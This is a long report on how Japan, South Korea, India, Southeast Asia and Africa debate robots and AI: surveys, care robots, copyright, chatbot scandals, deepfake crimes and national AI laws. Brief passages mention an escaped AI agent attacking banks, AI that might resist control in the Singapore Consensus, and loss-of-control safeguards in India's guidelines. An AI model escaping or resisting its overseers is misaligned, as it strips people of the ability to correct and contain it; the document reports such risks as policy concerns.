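*日本人とロボット* (Kureha, 2021), a critique of techno-animism, traces the idea to a 1973 lecture by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao, who said that Japan's gods had begun to live in machines as well as in nature. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their televisions. Takuji Okuno named this attitude "techno-animism" in 1983, and the American anthropologist Anne Allison popularized the term in 2006.

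Some technologists also say that Westerners fear robots more than the Japanese do. In MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, Joi Ito attributes Western fear partly to religion and partly to the history of slavery, which left powerful people afraid of revolt. Anime News Network (2014) describes a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in which the roboticist Heather Knight contrasts cuddly Japanese robots with scary American ones.

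The stories are less one-sided than this suggests. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, and Ito admits that Americans have R2-D2. People can also believe that an object has a soul without liking it. Kureha points out that in Japanese folklore old tools could acquire souls and then curse people. Researchers have found children abusing a robot that they thought of as humanlike.

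### Are the Japanese unusually friendly to robots?

In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave a 14-item questionnaire to 467 people from seven countries. About half belonged to online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the researchers recruited most of the others at universities. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a more negative attitude. It leaves out Mexico, which had only 21 participants.

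| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

Contrary to the popular account, Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese were concerned about robots' effect on society, but these averages only weakly support that, since only the Americans and the Dutch were less negative than the Japanese. The Japanese scored highest on emotions, but only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and barely so.

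The published figures also contain an error. The Japanese average for interaction is listed as 1.75 overall, but 3.23 for Aibo fans and 2.07 for everyone else, and an overall average cannot be lower than both group averages. The study gives reason to doubt that the Japanese are uniquely fond of robots, but it is not a sound basis for ranking countries.

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) compared 479 academics at an American university with 237 at a Japanese one. The academics answered a questionnaire and took implicit association tests, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who associates robots with unpleasantness should be faster when "robot" and "unpleasant" share a key than when "robot" and "pleasant" do. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it may pick up associations that people have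 absorbed from their surroundings and do not endorse.

Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, compared with about half of the Americans, the fairest comparison is between men. When asked directly, Japanese and American men both preferred people to robots, though the Americans' preference was a little stronger (−2.23, against −1.76 on a scale from −3 to +3). The Japanese men also reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots. But the two groups scored identically on the test with pleasant and unpleasant words, and both associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and this association was somewhat stronger among the Americans.

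One possible reason for the difference between the two methods is that Japanese academics feel some pressure to sound friendly to robots. MacDorman and colleagues also think jobs and policy explain more of the country's acceptance of robots than Shinto animism, which Japanese researchers often cited but nobody admitted to believing in. Japanese companies that installed robots generally retrained workers instead of dismissing them, so workers had less to fear.

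Some evidence supports part of the popular account. Kureha cites two surveys in which Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish or American students to say that objects can have souls. In two other studies, Japanese participants liked humanlike robots more than Europeans did, though another found Americans more at ease with such robots than Japanese participants were. But in the chatbot experiment described earlier, Japanese adults were more inclined than Americans to see a mind in technology and also more unnerved by a person who had bonded with a chatbot, so seeing a mind in machines doesn't guarantee comfort with them.

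All these robot studies predate ChatGPT, and most used students, academics or hobbyists. They are better evidence against sweeping claims about "the Japanese" than for any particular account of what the Japanese public now thinks of AI.

### The government's robots and the nursing home's

In 2007 Shinzo Abe's first government published Innovation 25, a vision of Japanese life in 2025. It promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010). It also described an imaginary future household, the Inobe family. In the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that "renovation" would be more accurate than "innovation", because the plan used new technology to reinforce the traditional male-headed family.

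Robertson, who has studied Japanese robotics for more than a decade, told White that robots tend to reflect the priorities of the governments and companies that pay for them. She also warned that most consumer robots are one-off prototypes, which their makers show in edited and sped-up videos.

Robertson has nevertheless written that Shinto leads the Japanese to see robots as living things. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, objects that techno-animism is a belief about what other people believe, and that it repeats the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom. For instance, scholars have cited a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as evidence of animism, but the people responsible for it told a reporter that it never forgot an anniversary and performed services for free. Factories held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s, but stopped once robots became common.

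The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a nursing home that tried out a lifting machine called Hug, a furry robot seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, he says that over 80% of the care workers reported back pain, but they rejected Hug perhaps more than any other robot. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

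Some residents liked Paro, but the robots did not save the staff enough time, and the home adopted none of the three. It later started using robot vacuum cleaners. Allison's review of Wright's *Robots Won’t Save Japan* reports that in 2019 only about 10% of more than 9,000 Japanese care facilities had introduced any care robot.

A more recent figure seems to contradict this. Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* reports that almost three-quarters of nursing homes used at least one robot in 2022. Much of the difference probably comes from how "robot" is defined. The later figure includes monitoring systems, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident may fall, and these were the most popular type. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes research that is more favourable to robots than Wright's,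 and suggests that they can take over indirect tasks while people do the more human parts of care. Japanese nursing homes do adopt useful machines, but using a bed sensor probably has little to do with believing that machines have souls.

Public accounts of care robots can still sound much like Innovation 25. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, examines how developers present social robots as already safe and reliable. It finds that such accounts often overlook the robots' intended users.

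### Ageing, copyright and Japan's AI law

About 29% of Japan's population is 65 or older, and the health ministry expects the country to need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Politicians therefore have reason to discuss automation more as a remedy for labour shortages than as a threat to jobs. Besides robots, Vogt and Koenig list care workers from Southeast Asia and efforts to recruit more women and older people as remedies. According to MacDorman and colleagues, some planners prefer robots to large-scale immigration, a political preference that can be explained without religion.

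The most heated Japanese dispute about AI is over copyright. Since 2019 the law has generally let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the owners' interests. When the Agency for Cultural Affairs consulted the public on its guidance in early 2024, it received about 25,000 comments. That autumn, well-known voice actors began campaigning against unauthorised AI copies of their voices. In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspaper companies sued Perplexity, an American AI search company. Two months later a trade body whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop using its members' work to train its video generator, Sora 2.

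Some of Japan's most prominent critics of AI companies now come from the industry that created Astro Boy. Their complaint is about consent and payment, and it does not imply a dislike of robots.

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025. In its summary of the law, the government justified it on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. A government white paper that year reported that 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. These figures are some evidence against the idea that the Japanese are especially at ease with intelligent machines, although low use can also reflect cautious employers or a lack of need.

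The law imposes no fines. It created a headquarters under the prime minister to promote AI, and it lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies. In January 2026 the government asked X to improve its safeguards after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The law depends on companies agreeing to such requests.

### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in Seoul. Go is much more popular in South Korea than in the West. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a newspaper's Go correspondent who said many people had drunk alcohol after a gloomy night. *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study of how people perceived AI during the match, describes awe and a great deal of fear.

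South Koreans also worried that their country was falling behind. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes a report of newspaper headlines to that effect. Two days after the final game, President Park Geun-hye said that South Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late. Her government promised 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the science ministry's strategy as a response to soaring public attention.

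By December the government had a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society" (Sung and Hwang, *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, 2017). The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase, though officials had paid it little attention before the match. The shock gave the government a reason to build more AI, and there was no comparable push to restrain it.

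Newspapers also discussed harms. *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) examined 525 articles from the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the left-leaning *Hankyoreh*, published between January 2016 and June 2017. The main unresolved issues were disappearing jobs, errors and misuse, and how schools should prepare people for AI. Nearly all of this period came after the match, so the study cannot show how much AlphaGo changed the coverage. Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, treats "AlphaGo shock" and "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as buzzwords and asks what the people who used them wanted to achieve.

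### Lee Luda and private conversations

The next big controversy was about privacy and abuse. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old female student. Hundreds of thousands of people talked to it within weeks. Some men exchanged tips on how to draw it into sexual conversations, and the chatbot insulted lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks.

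It also emerged that Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to another of its apps, which claimed to analyse their relationships. Choi reports in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that Lawyers for a Democratic Society, known as Minbyun, and three other civic groups demanded a government investigation. Nearly 300 people had signed up for a collective lawsuit by late January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

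The privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the company had used data from around 600,000 people, so the fine was about 172 won (15 US cents) per person. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered damages of up to 400,000 won per plaintiff. It rejected the company's argument that training the chatbot was scientific research and so did not require consent. MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports that Scatter Lab has appealed.

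### Sexual deepfakes in schools

In August 2024, three months after South Korea hosted an international AI summit, journalists and social media users exposed groups on the messaging app Telegram that traded fake sexual images of real women and girls. Many of the groups were organised by school or university, and one channel had about 220,000 members. Students circulated lists of hundreds of schools with possible victims.

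Police recorded 1,202 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, compared with 180 in 2023. They recorded 297 in the first seven months of 2024, so the monthly rate roughly quadrupled after July. Part of that increase must have come from more victims reporting cases once the subject was in the news. Police caught 682 suspects over the year, 548 of them teenagers.

Thousands of women protested in Seoul that September. Many saw the deepfakes as the latest in a series of digital sex crimes that the authorities had not taken seriously enough. They remembered the "Nth Room" case of 2019 and 2020, in which men on Telegram had blackmailed women and girls into making sexual images.

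On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to knowingly possess or watch sexual deepfakes, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It also raised the maximum for making them from five years to seven, and stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. Politicians had taken about a month to pass these changes. When the education ministry later surveyed secondary school students, 89% called sexual deepfakes a crime, but 55% thought people made them "for fun".

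### AI textbooks and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024. The same day, it passed a bill removing official textbook status from AI-powered digital textbooks, which the education ministry planned to introduce in March 2025. The software would adjust exercises to each pupil. More than 50,000 people had signed a petition to delay the textbooks, mainly because parents feared that more screen time would harm children's concentration and reading.

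The acting president vetoed the textbook bill, and the ministry let schools decide whether to adopt the textbooks. About a third did. Teachers complained of technical faults and extra work. In August 2025, after a change of government, the Assembly succeeded in removing the textbooks' official status. Party politics probably mattered, because the textbooks had been a flagship policy of Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who lost office after declaring martial law. Many of the objections would also have applied to tablets without AI.

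South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medical care, hiring or lending. They must label realistic AI-generated images and video. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The Act also provides support for data centres, training data and AI companies.

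Both businesses and campaigners were unhappy with the Act. Shortly before it took effect, only 2% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed had a plan to comply. Minbyun, which had demanded the investigation of Scatter Lab five years earlier, joined other groups in objecting that the Act mostly protected "users" such as hospitals and banks, and did little for the patients and borrowers their systems affect. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government suspended fines for at least a year, so no company could face one in 2026.

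### Events, policy and older traditions

The scandals do not seem to have made South Koreans gloomy about AI in general. In Pew interviews around the beginning of 2020, 69% said AI was good for society. The polling company Hankook Research titled its report on a November 2023 survey "Coexistence of expectations and concerns about artificial intelligence". In Pew's 25-country survey in early 2025, months after the deepfake protests, South Korea had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, and a majority felt equally concerned and excited. These polls asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend, but they suggest that people can demand prison sentences for one use of AI and remain hopeful about the technology.

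Japanese critics of AI have concentrated on copyright, while South Koreans have marched against deepfakes. Both countries are rich and ageing, with long Buddhist and Confucian traditions and large electronics industries, so these traits cannot explain the difference. Recent events explain South Korea's debate much better, and the country's laws and spending plans often followed those events within weeks. In Japan, the size of the comics and animation industries and a permissive copyright law explain the focus on copyright more directly than Shinto does.

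Culture still matters apart from any belief about spirits in machines. The anger over deepfakes drew on years of conflict about how South Korean institutions treat women, and Japanese care workers had firm ideas about the right way to touch an elderly person. Researchers could better test techno-animism by asking the same people whether objects can have souls and whether they would accept particular uses of AI, then checking whether the first answer predicts the second after accounting for age, work and experience with the technology.

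## The debate over development and harm in India and Southeast Asia

Millions of young people in India look for their first job every year, whereas ageing Japan wants machines to make up for a shortage of workers. The Indian government presents AI mainly as a source of growth and better public services, as do most Southeast Asian governments. Critics in both regions point to people already harmed by automated systems, and by late 2026 some officials had become more cautious.

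### India's case for adopting AI quickly

In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes them as a heavily revised version of a January draft. A committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran based the guidelines on seven principles, or *sutras*. One of these, "Innovation over Restraint", prioritizes responsible innovation over caution when all else is equal.

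The committee argued that widespread use of AI would raise productivity, which would bring growth and jobs. Systems that speak Indian languages could also help people who cannot read well or live far from a doctor. The committee thought existing laws already covered many of the harms, so India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". On this view, strict rules also harm people, such as patients who never get a diagnosis. The committee valued safety partly because people who distrust AI will not use it and will miss its benefits.

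India's model for spreading AI is its digital public infrastructure, shared systems that many public and private services can use. The best known are Aadhaar, a biometric identity number, and UPI, an instant payment network. A farmer could, for example, ask a chatbot in Bhojpuri about crop insurance, prove her identity with Aadhaar and receive any payout through UPI. The committee recommended this approach to other countries in the Global South that cannot afford to build everything from scratch.

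UPI is good evidence that India can spread a technology cheaply, but weaker evidence that AI will work as well. A farmer can easily see whether a payment has arrived, but may not be able to tell when a chatbot has misunderstood the insurance rules.

The committee's six categories of risk include loss of control, for which it recommended human review of critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for people to follow. It also warned that AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which could help parents to abort girls illegally, a problem that European or American lists seldom include. Job losses are not one of the six categories, although the committee did want more training for workers.

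Most of the recommended safeguards are voluntary. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) insisted that the guidelines do not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But enforcement remains with existing regulators, such as the central bank, and the guidelines give nobody a new power to stop such a system.

### Jobs, deepfakes, welfare and data work

India's information technology industry employs nearly six million people, many of whom write, test and maintain software for foreign companies. AI agents now do a good deal of that work. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the industry's largest company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, though its chief executive blamed mismatched skills, not AI. In October the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, which counts technology services jobs more broadly, warned that they could fall from at least 7.5 million to six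 million by 2031 if India failed to adapt. It also said AI could create up to four million jobs.

Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, cites a survey in which 72% of Indian technology workers were considering a change of career and 56% did not want their children to enter the industry. The article appeared in China's *Global Times*, which has little reason to flatter India, but it reports a net loss of only 1,427 jobs in one quarter, or roughly one in 4,000. Software exports, however, grew by 8.2% over the year. An industry that used to hire huge numbers of graduates may now be able to grow without hiring them, and this would not show up in layoff figures, which exclude people who were never hired.

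Deepfakes became a national issue in India in November 2023, when a video put the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful posts within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists the new rules among India's existing safeguards and notes that deepfakes disproportionately target women. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that nobody can review a post properly in three hours, so platforms will also remove lawful criticism.

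The welfare cases are the most serious challenge to the official argument, because they involve the kind of linked databases that the government wants AI to build on. The state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records and identify households too well off for subsidised food. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the system had wrongly matched a poor rickshaw puller to a car owner with a similar name, and that officials had refused his family rations. The Supreme Court ordered a recheck of cancelled ration cards, and by July 2022 officials had examined 205,734 applications and found 15,471 households eligible, about 7.5%. That figure leaves out families who never reapplied. In the state of Haryana, a 102-year-old man whose pension had stopped because official records listed him as dead rode through the streets in a mock wedding procession to prove he was alive.

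These mistakes resemble those in the Dutch benefits scandal, but they have not brought down an Indian government. Poverty makes such errors more dangerous, because an Indian family that loses its rations may go hungry. Poverty is therefore a reason both to want better public services and to be careful about automating them.

Officials and critics also disagree about data work, such as labelling images to train AI. The government cites 570 data labs, which teach data annotation and other skills in smaller cities, as an achievement. In February 2026 *The Guardian* interviewed Indian women who reviewed violent and sexual material to train AI, one of whom viewed up to 800 images and videos a day. Conditions in data work can be better. *Time* reported in 2023 that Karya, a non-profit company in Bengaluru, was paying people at least $5 an hour, almost 20 times the minimum wage, to record speech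 in Indian languages.

### The argument over slowing frontier AI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI broadly agreed.

Indian officials replied that this was not a reason for India to slow down. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) reports that sources in the IT ministry distinguished frontier models from India's work, which is mostly on applications for its own people. They said the government was concerned about safety and was tightening the rules for reporting incidents. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) adds that a pause could delay capabilities India is only starting to build.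 The government had chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, including one from the start-up Sarvam for a model with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Analysts made a similar point in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), which describes adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences as India's more immediate concern.

The ministry's argument is sound but limited. Amodei had not asked Indian companies to stop making farming apps, and the argument does not settle whether India should support limits on American and Chinese developers. Frontier AI could also endanger countries that do not build it, since an escaped agent could attack a bank in Mumbai as easily as one in New York.

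The head of Nasscom, India's technology trade body, said Indian companies would have five to ten years of AI to put into practice even if innovation stopped at once, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). The remark was not meant to support a slowdown abroad, but it gives India a reason to welcome one. If it is right, a pause at the frontier would do India little harm for several years. A long pause could still hurt if it kept India behind the current leaders.

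Other Indians took the danger more seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) described the usual camps as people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think its makers are fooling everyone, and people who don't know. They proposed a fourth camp that believes both of the first two claims. Their point matters in India, where people who distrust American companies can easily dismiss the warnings. In *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), the environmental magazine Down To Earth asked whether safety systems were failing to keep up. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

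Some doubted that a slowdown could happen at all. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, said that competition would keep models improving and that China might carry on if the United States stopped. Desai could be right about how rivals would behave even if the danger from AI is severe.

The Indian government's position on regulation changed within weeks. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that on 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come to regulate AI. He promised a consultation paper within a month that would put safety first and also give prominence to deepfakes and worker training, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that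 later that month he said the risks now justified a law.

The paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Frontier AI was now affecting Indian policy, less than three months after officials had set it apart from India's own work. Officials still spoke of AI as an opportunity, however. Two days earlier, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had said that India must seize its chance in robotics, as reported in IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

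### Why Indians became more nervous

The evidence above concerns officials, business leaders and writers. The main evidence of a change among the Indian public is the 14-point rise in nervousness that Ipsos recorded between 2024 and 2025. Ipsos did not ask people why they were nervous, so any explanation has to rely on timing and other surveys.

Fear for jobs is a plausible cause. In January 2025 the government's annual *Economic Survey* cited research from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, in which 68% of white-collar employees expected AI to automate their jobs at least partly within five years. Ipsos interviewed people two months later, so the job cuts at Tata Consultancy Services that July could not have affected their answers.

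Fraud may also have contributed to the rise. In 2024, criminals posing as police on video calls persuaded many Indians that they were under "digital arrest" and had to pay. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about these calls in a radio address that October. Many of the calls needed no AI, but people who hear about fake policemen and fake celebrities at the same time may well connect the two. The deepfake of Mandanna is a weaker explanation because it was already notorious before the 2024 survey.

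People were also using AI more. In March 2025 the chatbot Grok's replies in Hindi slang amused and offended Indians, and soon afterwards many used ChatGPT to turn family photographs into cartoons. Wider use might make people both more excited and more nervous, but excitement rose by only two points, so wider use alone does not explain much of the rise in nervousness.

Jobs and fraud therefore seem the most likely explanations, and researchers could test them. If jobs were the main reason, nervousness should have risen most among graduates in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad. If fraud was the main reason, it should have risen at least as much among older people who don't work.

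### Scam compounds and deepfakes in Southeast Asia

Indian officials traced many of the fraudulent calls to Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, where criminal gangs run compounds full of people who defraud strangers online. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out scams. Recruiters often lure them with advertisements for ordinary jobs and then prevent them from leaving.

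AI makes it easier for scam compounds in Southeast Asia to deceive people. Former forced labourers told Reuters in 2025 that they had routinely used ChatGPT, for instance to write convincing messages to Americans. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported that mentions of deepfakes rose by more than 600% during 2024 on the online channels it monitored for criminal activity in the region. This figure doesn't measure how often deepfakes were used in crimes, and some sellers surely exaggerate what their software can do. Even so, the compounds both misuse AI and exploit workers, and a safety test that looks only at the model would miss the exploitation.

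In Indonesia, fraudsters made a video in which President Prabowo Subianto appeared to offer people financial aid, then charged them a fee to receive it. Police arrested a suspect in early 2025. That August, another video appeared to show the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. Her ministry said it was a deepfake. Looters raided her home at the end of the month during large protests over politicians' allowances, so it is hard to tell how much the video contributed.

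In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, over the sexualised images that also led Japan to approach X. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said such images violate human rights and dignity. Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed, and all three restored access after promises of better safeguards. People in these countries are among the more hopeful about AI, yet their governments acted faster than most in Europe.

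### ASEAN's voluntary guide and Vietnam's law

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. It advises companies to assess risks, decide how much human involvement each use requires and explain their systems to users. Reuters reported in 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. According to Reuters, the draft asked companies to consider cultural differences and did not ban any category of AI. European officials had hoped that Asian governments would copy the EU's stricter approach.

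IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from an Indian defence think tank, contrasts the EU's emphasis on ethical values with ASEAN's on digital growth. Politics also helps to explain why ASEAN's guide is so mild. ASEAN works by consensus, and members as different as rich Singapore and Myanmar, which is in a civil war, probably could not have agreed on anything much stronger.

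Vietnam has gone further on its own. In December 2025 its National Assembly passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk, imposes binding duties on companies and supports the domestic industry. Vietnam is poorer than Malaysia or Thailand, and its people are also generally hopeful about AI, so neither poverty nor optimism necessarily leads to voluntary rules. A one-party state that already controls online speech closely may find it easier to regulate a new technology, but its law may protect the state as well as the public.

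In 2023 *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who labelled data for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments. A voluntary guide for businesses that deploy AI in the region was unlikely to help them recover their wages, because they worked for a foreign company through a website.

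### Regional models and the wish not to choose sides

AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, started the SEA-LION family of language models in 2023 because foreign models contained too little information about the region. It said Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of the first model's training data, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. A model that confuses Malay with Indonesian, or fails to detect an insult in Thai, may be unsafe in ways that tests in English do not reveal.

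Later versions of SEA-LION adapted foreign models instead of being trained from scratch. AI Singapore built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme has limited sovereignty, since it depends on foreign models but can switch between American and Chinese ones.

Chip suppliers are harder to switch. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after they attracted attention in Washington. In July Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips, which the United States feared were reaching China through third countries. Malaysia's data centre industry depends on American chips and cloud companies, but China is the country's largest trading partner.

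The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people across the region which power ASEAN should side with if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States. A group split this evenly has good reason to avoid choosing. However, these are elite views, and ordinary people may not care which country their chatbots come from.

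When the Singapore government asked the country's writers in 2024 about training a local model on their work, many objected, even though it had presented the project as a way to represent the region better. They wanted to know how the government would protect their copyright and whether it would pay them.

### Why optimism and safety work coexist in Singapore

Singapore does more technical work on AI safety than any of its neighbours. In 2024 it was the only Southeast Asian country to help found the international network of AI safety institutes. Its government has developed AI Verify, a set of testing tools for companies, and organised tests of how models behave in Asian languages. In 2024 parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns.

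Singapore also works on the risk of losing control of AI. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials, including some from leading American and Chinese institutions. They produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. The section on control includes AI that might resist attempts to control it. In January 2026 the government published a framework for AI agents, advising companies to limit what an agent can access and to keep people accountable for its actions.

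Singaporeans are nevertheless more likely to say that AI products excite them than that the products make them nervous. The safety work may reassure them, since about four-fifths trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. The government also subsidises retraining, which may reduce the fear of losing work. But the surveys did not ask whether people had heard of AI Verify or the safety institute, and most probably had not. Many may simply trust the government in general, and some may hesitate to criticise it because Singapore restricts protest and public speech.

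Like Singaporeans, Indonesians are excited about AI, and they are nearly as likely to trust their government to regulate it, but Indonesia has done far less technical safety work. Public optimism and trust are therefore not enough to produce a policy like Singapore's.

Singapore's wealth and its role in the world economy explain the policy better. Singapore can afford specialists, and part of its income comes from foreign companies that trust its courts, banks and port. Reliable AI testing would add to that trust. A small country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing can also host researchers who might find it awkward to meet in either capital. Because most of its AI rules are voluntary, the government can promote both safety and adoption and rarely has to choose between them. A serious accident involving an AI agent would force that choice, and might also show how much of the public's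 calm depends on trust in the government.

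## Labour, data and resources in African and Latin American debate

Many African and Latin American critics of AI say foreign companies take cheap labour, data, water or electricity from their countries and keep most of the profit. Governments in both regions complain at least as often that they have too little AI. Both complaints apply in Kenya, where the outsourcing company Sama gave some poor young people better jobs than they could find elsewhere, but gave others work that a leading psychiatrist says traumatised them.

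### Data colonialism

Data colonialism is the claim that taking data and cheap labour from poorer countries repeats the pattern of colonial extraction. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised the term in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, which is mostly about data. They argue that empires treated other people's land as free for the taking, and that technology companies now treat the details of people's lives the same way. They do not claim that the violence is comparable. According to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), they see both China and the United States as poles of colonial power.

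Almost everyone with a phone supplies data, so Couldry and Mejias's theory applies to people in London as well as Lagos. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, focused on Africa in her 2020 essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. She argued that imported AI serves African needs poorly and crowds out local products. She also criticised some Africans, including speakers at a technology conference in Morocco who talked about "mining" people for data.

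*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms can continue colonial inequalities, for instance by affecting who gets resources and who suffers discrimination. It also warns scholars against "speaking for the oppressed".

That warning is relevant to the objection that the theory understates local choice and benefit. People use WhatsApp because it is useful, and they apply for data work because the alternatives are often worse, whereas colonial subjects rarely had such choices. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) replies that data labellers receive only a tiny part of the profits from AI and that their work offers "no way out of a cycle of colonial dependence". But a tiny share of a huge industry's profits can still be a large pay rise for someone in Nairobi. The evidence from Kenya is unusually good on both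 the benefits and the harms.

### Pay and psychological harm in Kenya

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. In Kenya, moderators who worked for Meta through the contractors Sama and Majorel allege in court papers that they earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in Europe and the United States (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Prices in Kenya are well under half of American prices, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

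*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) also gives monthly pay of about 21,000 shillings. At $2.20 (283 shillings) an hour, a worker would earn that in 74 hours, so the two figures probably refer to different workers or different parts of their pay.

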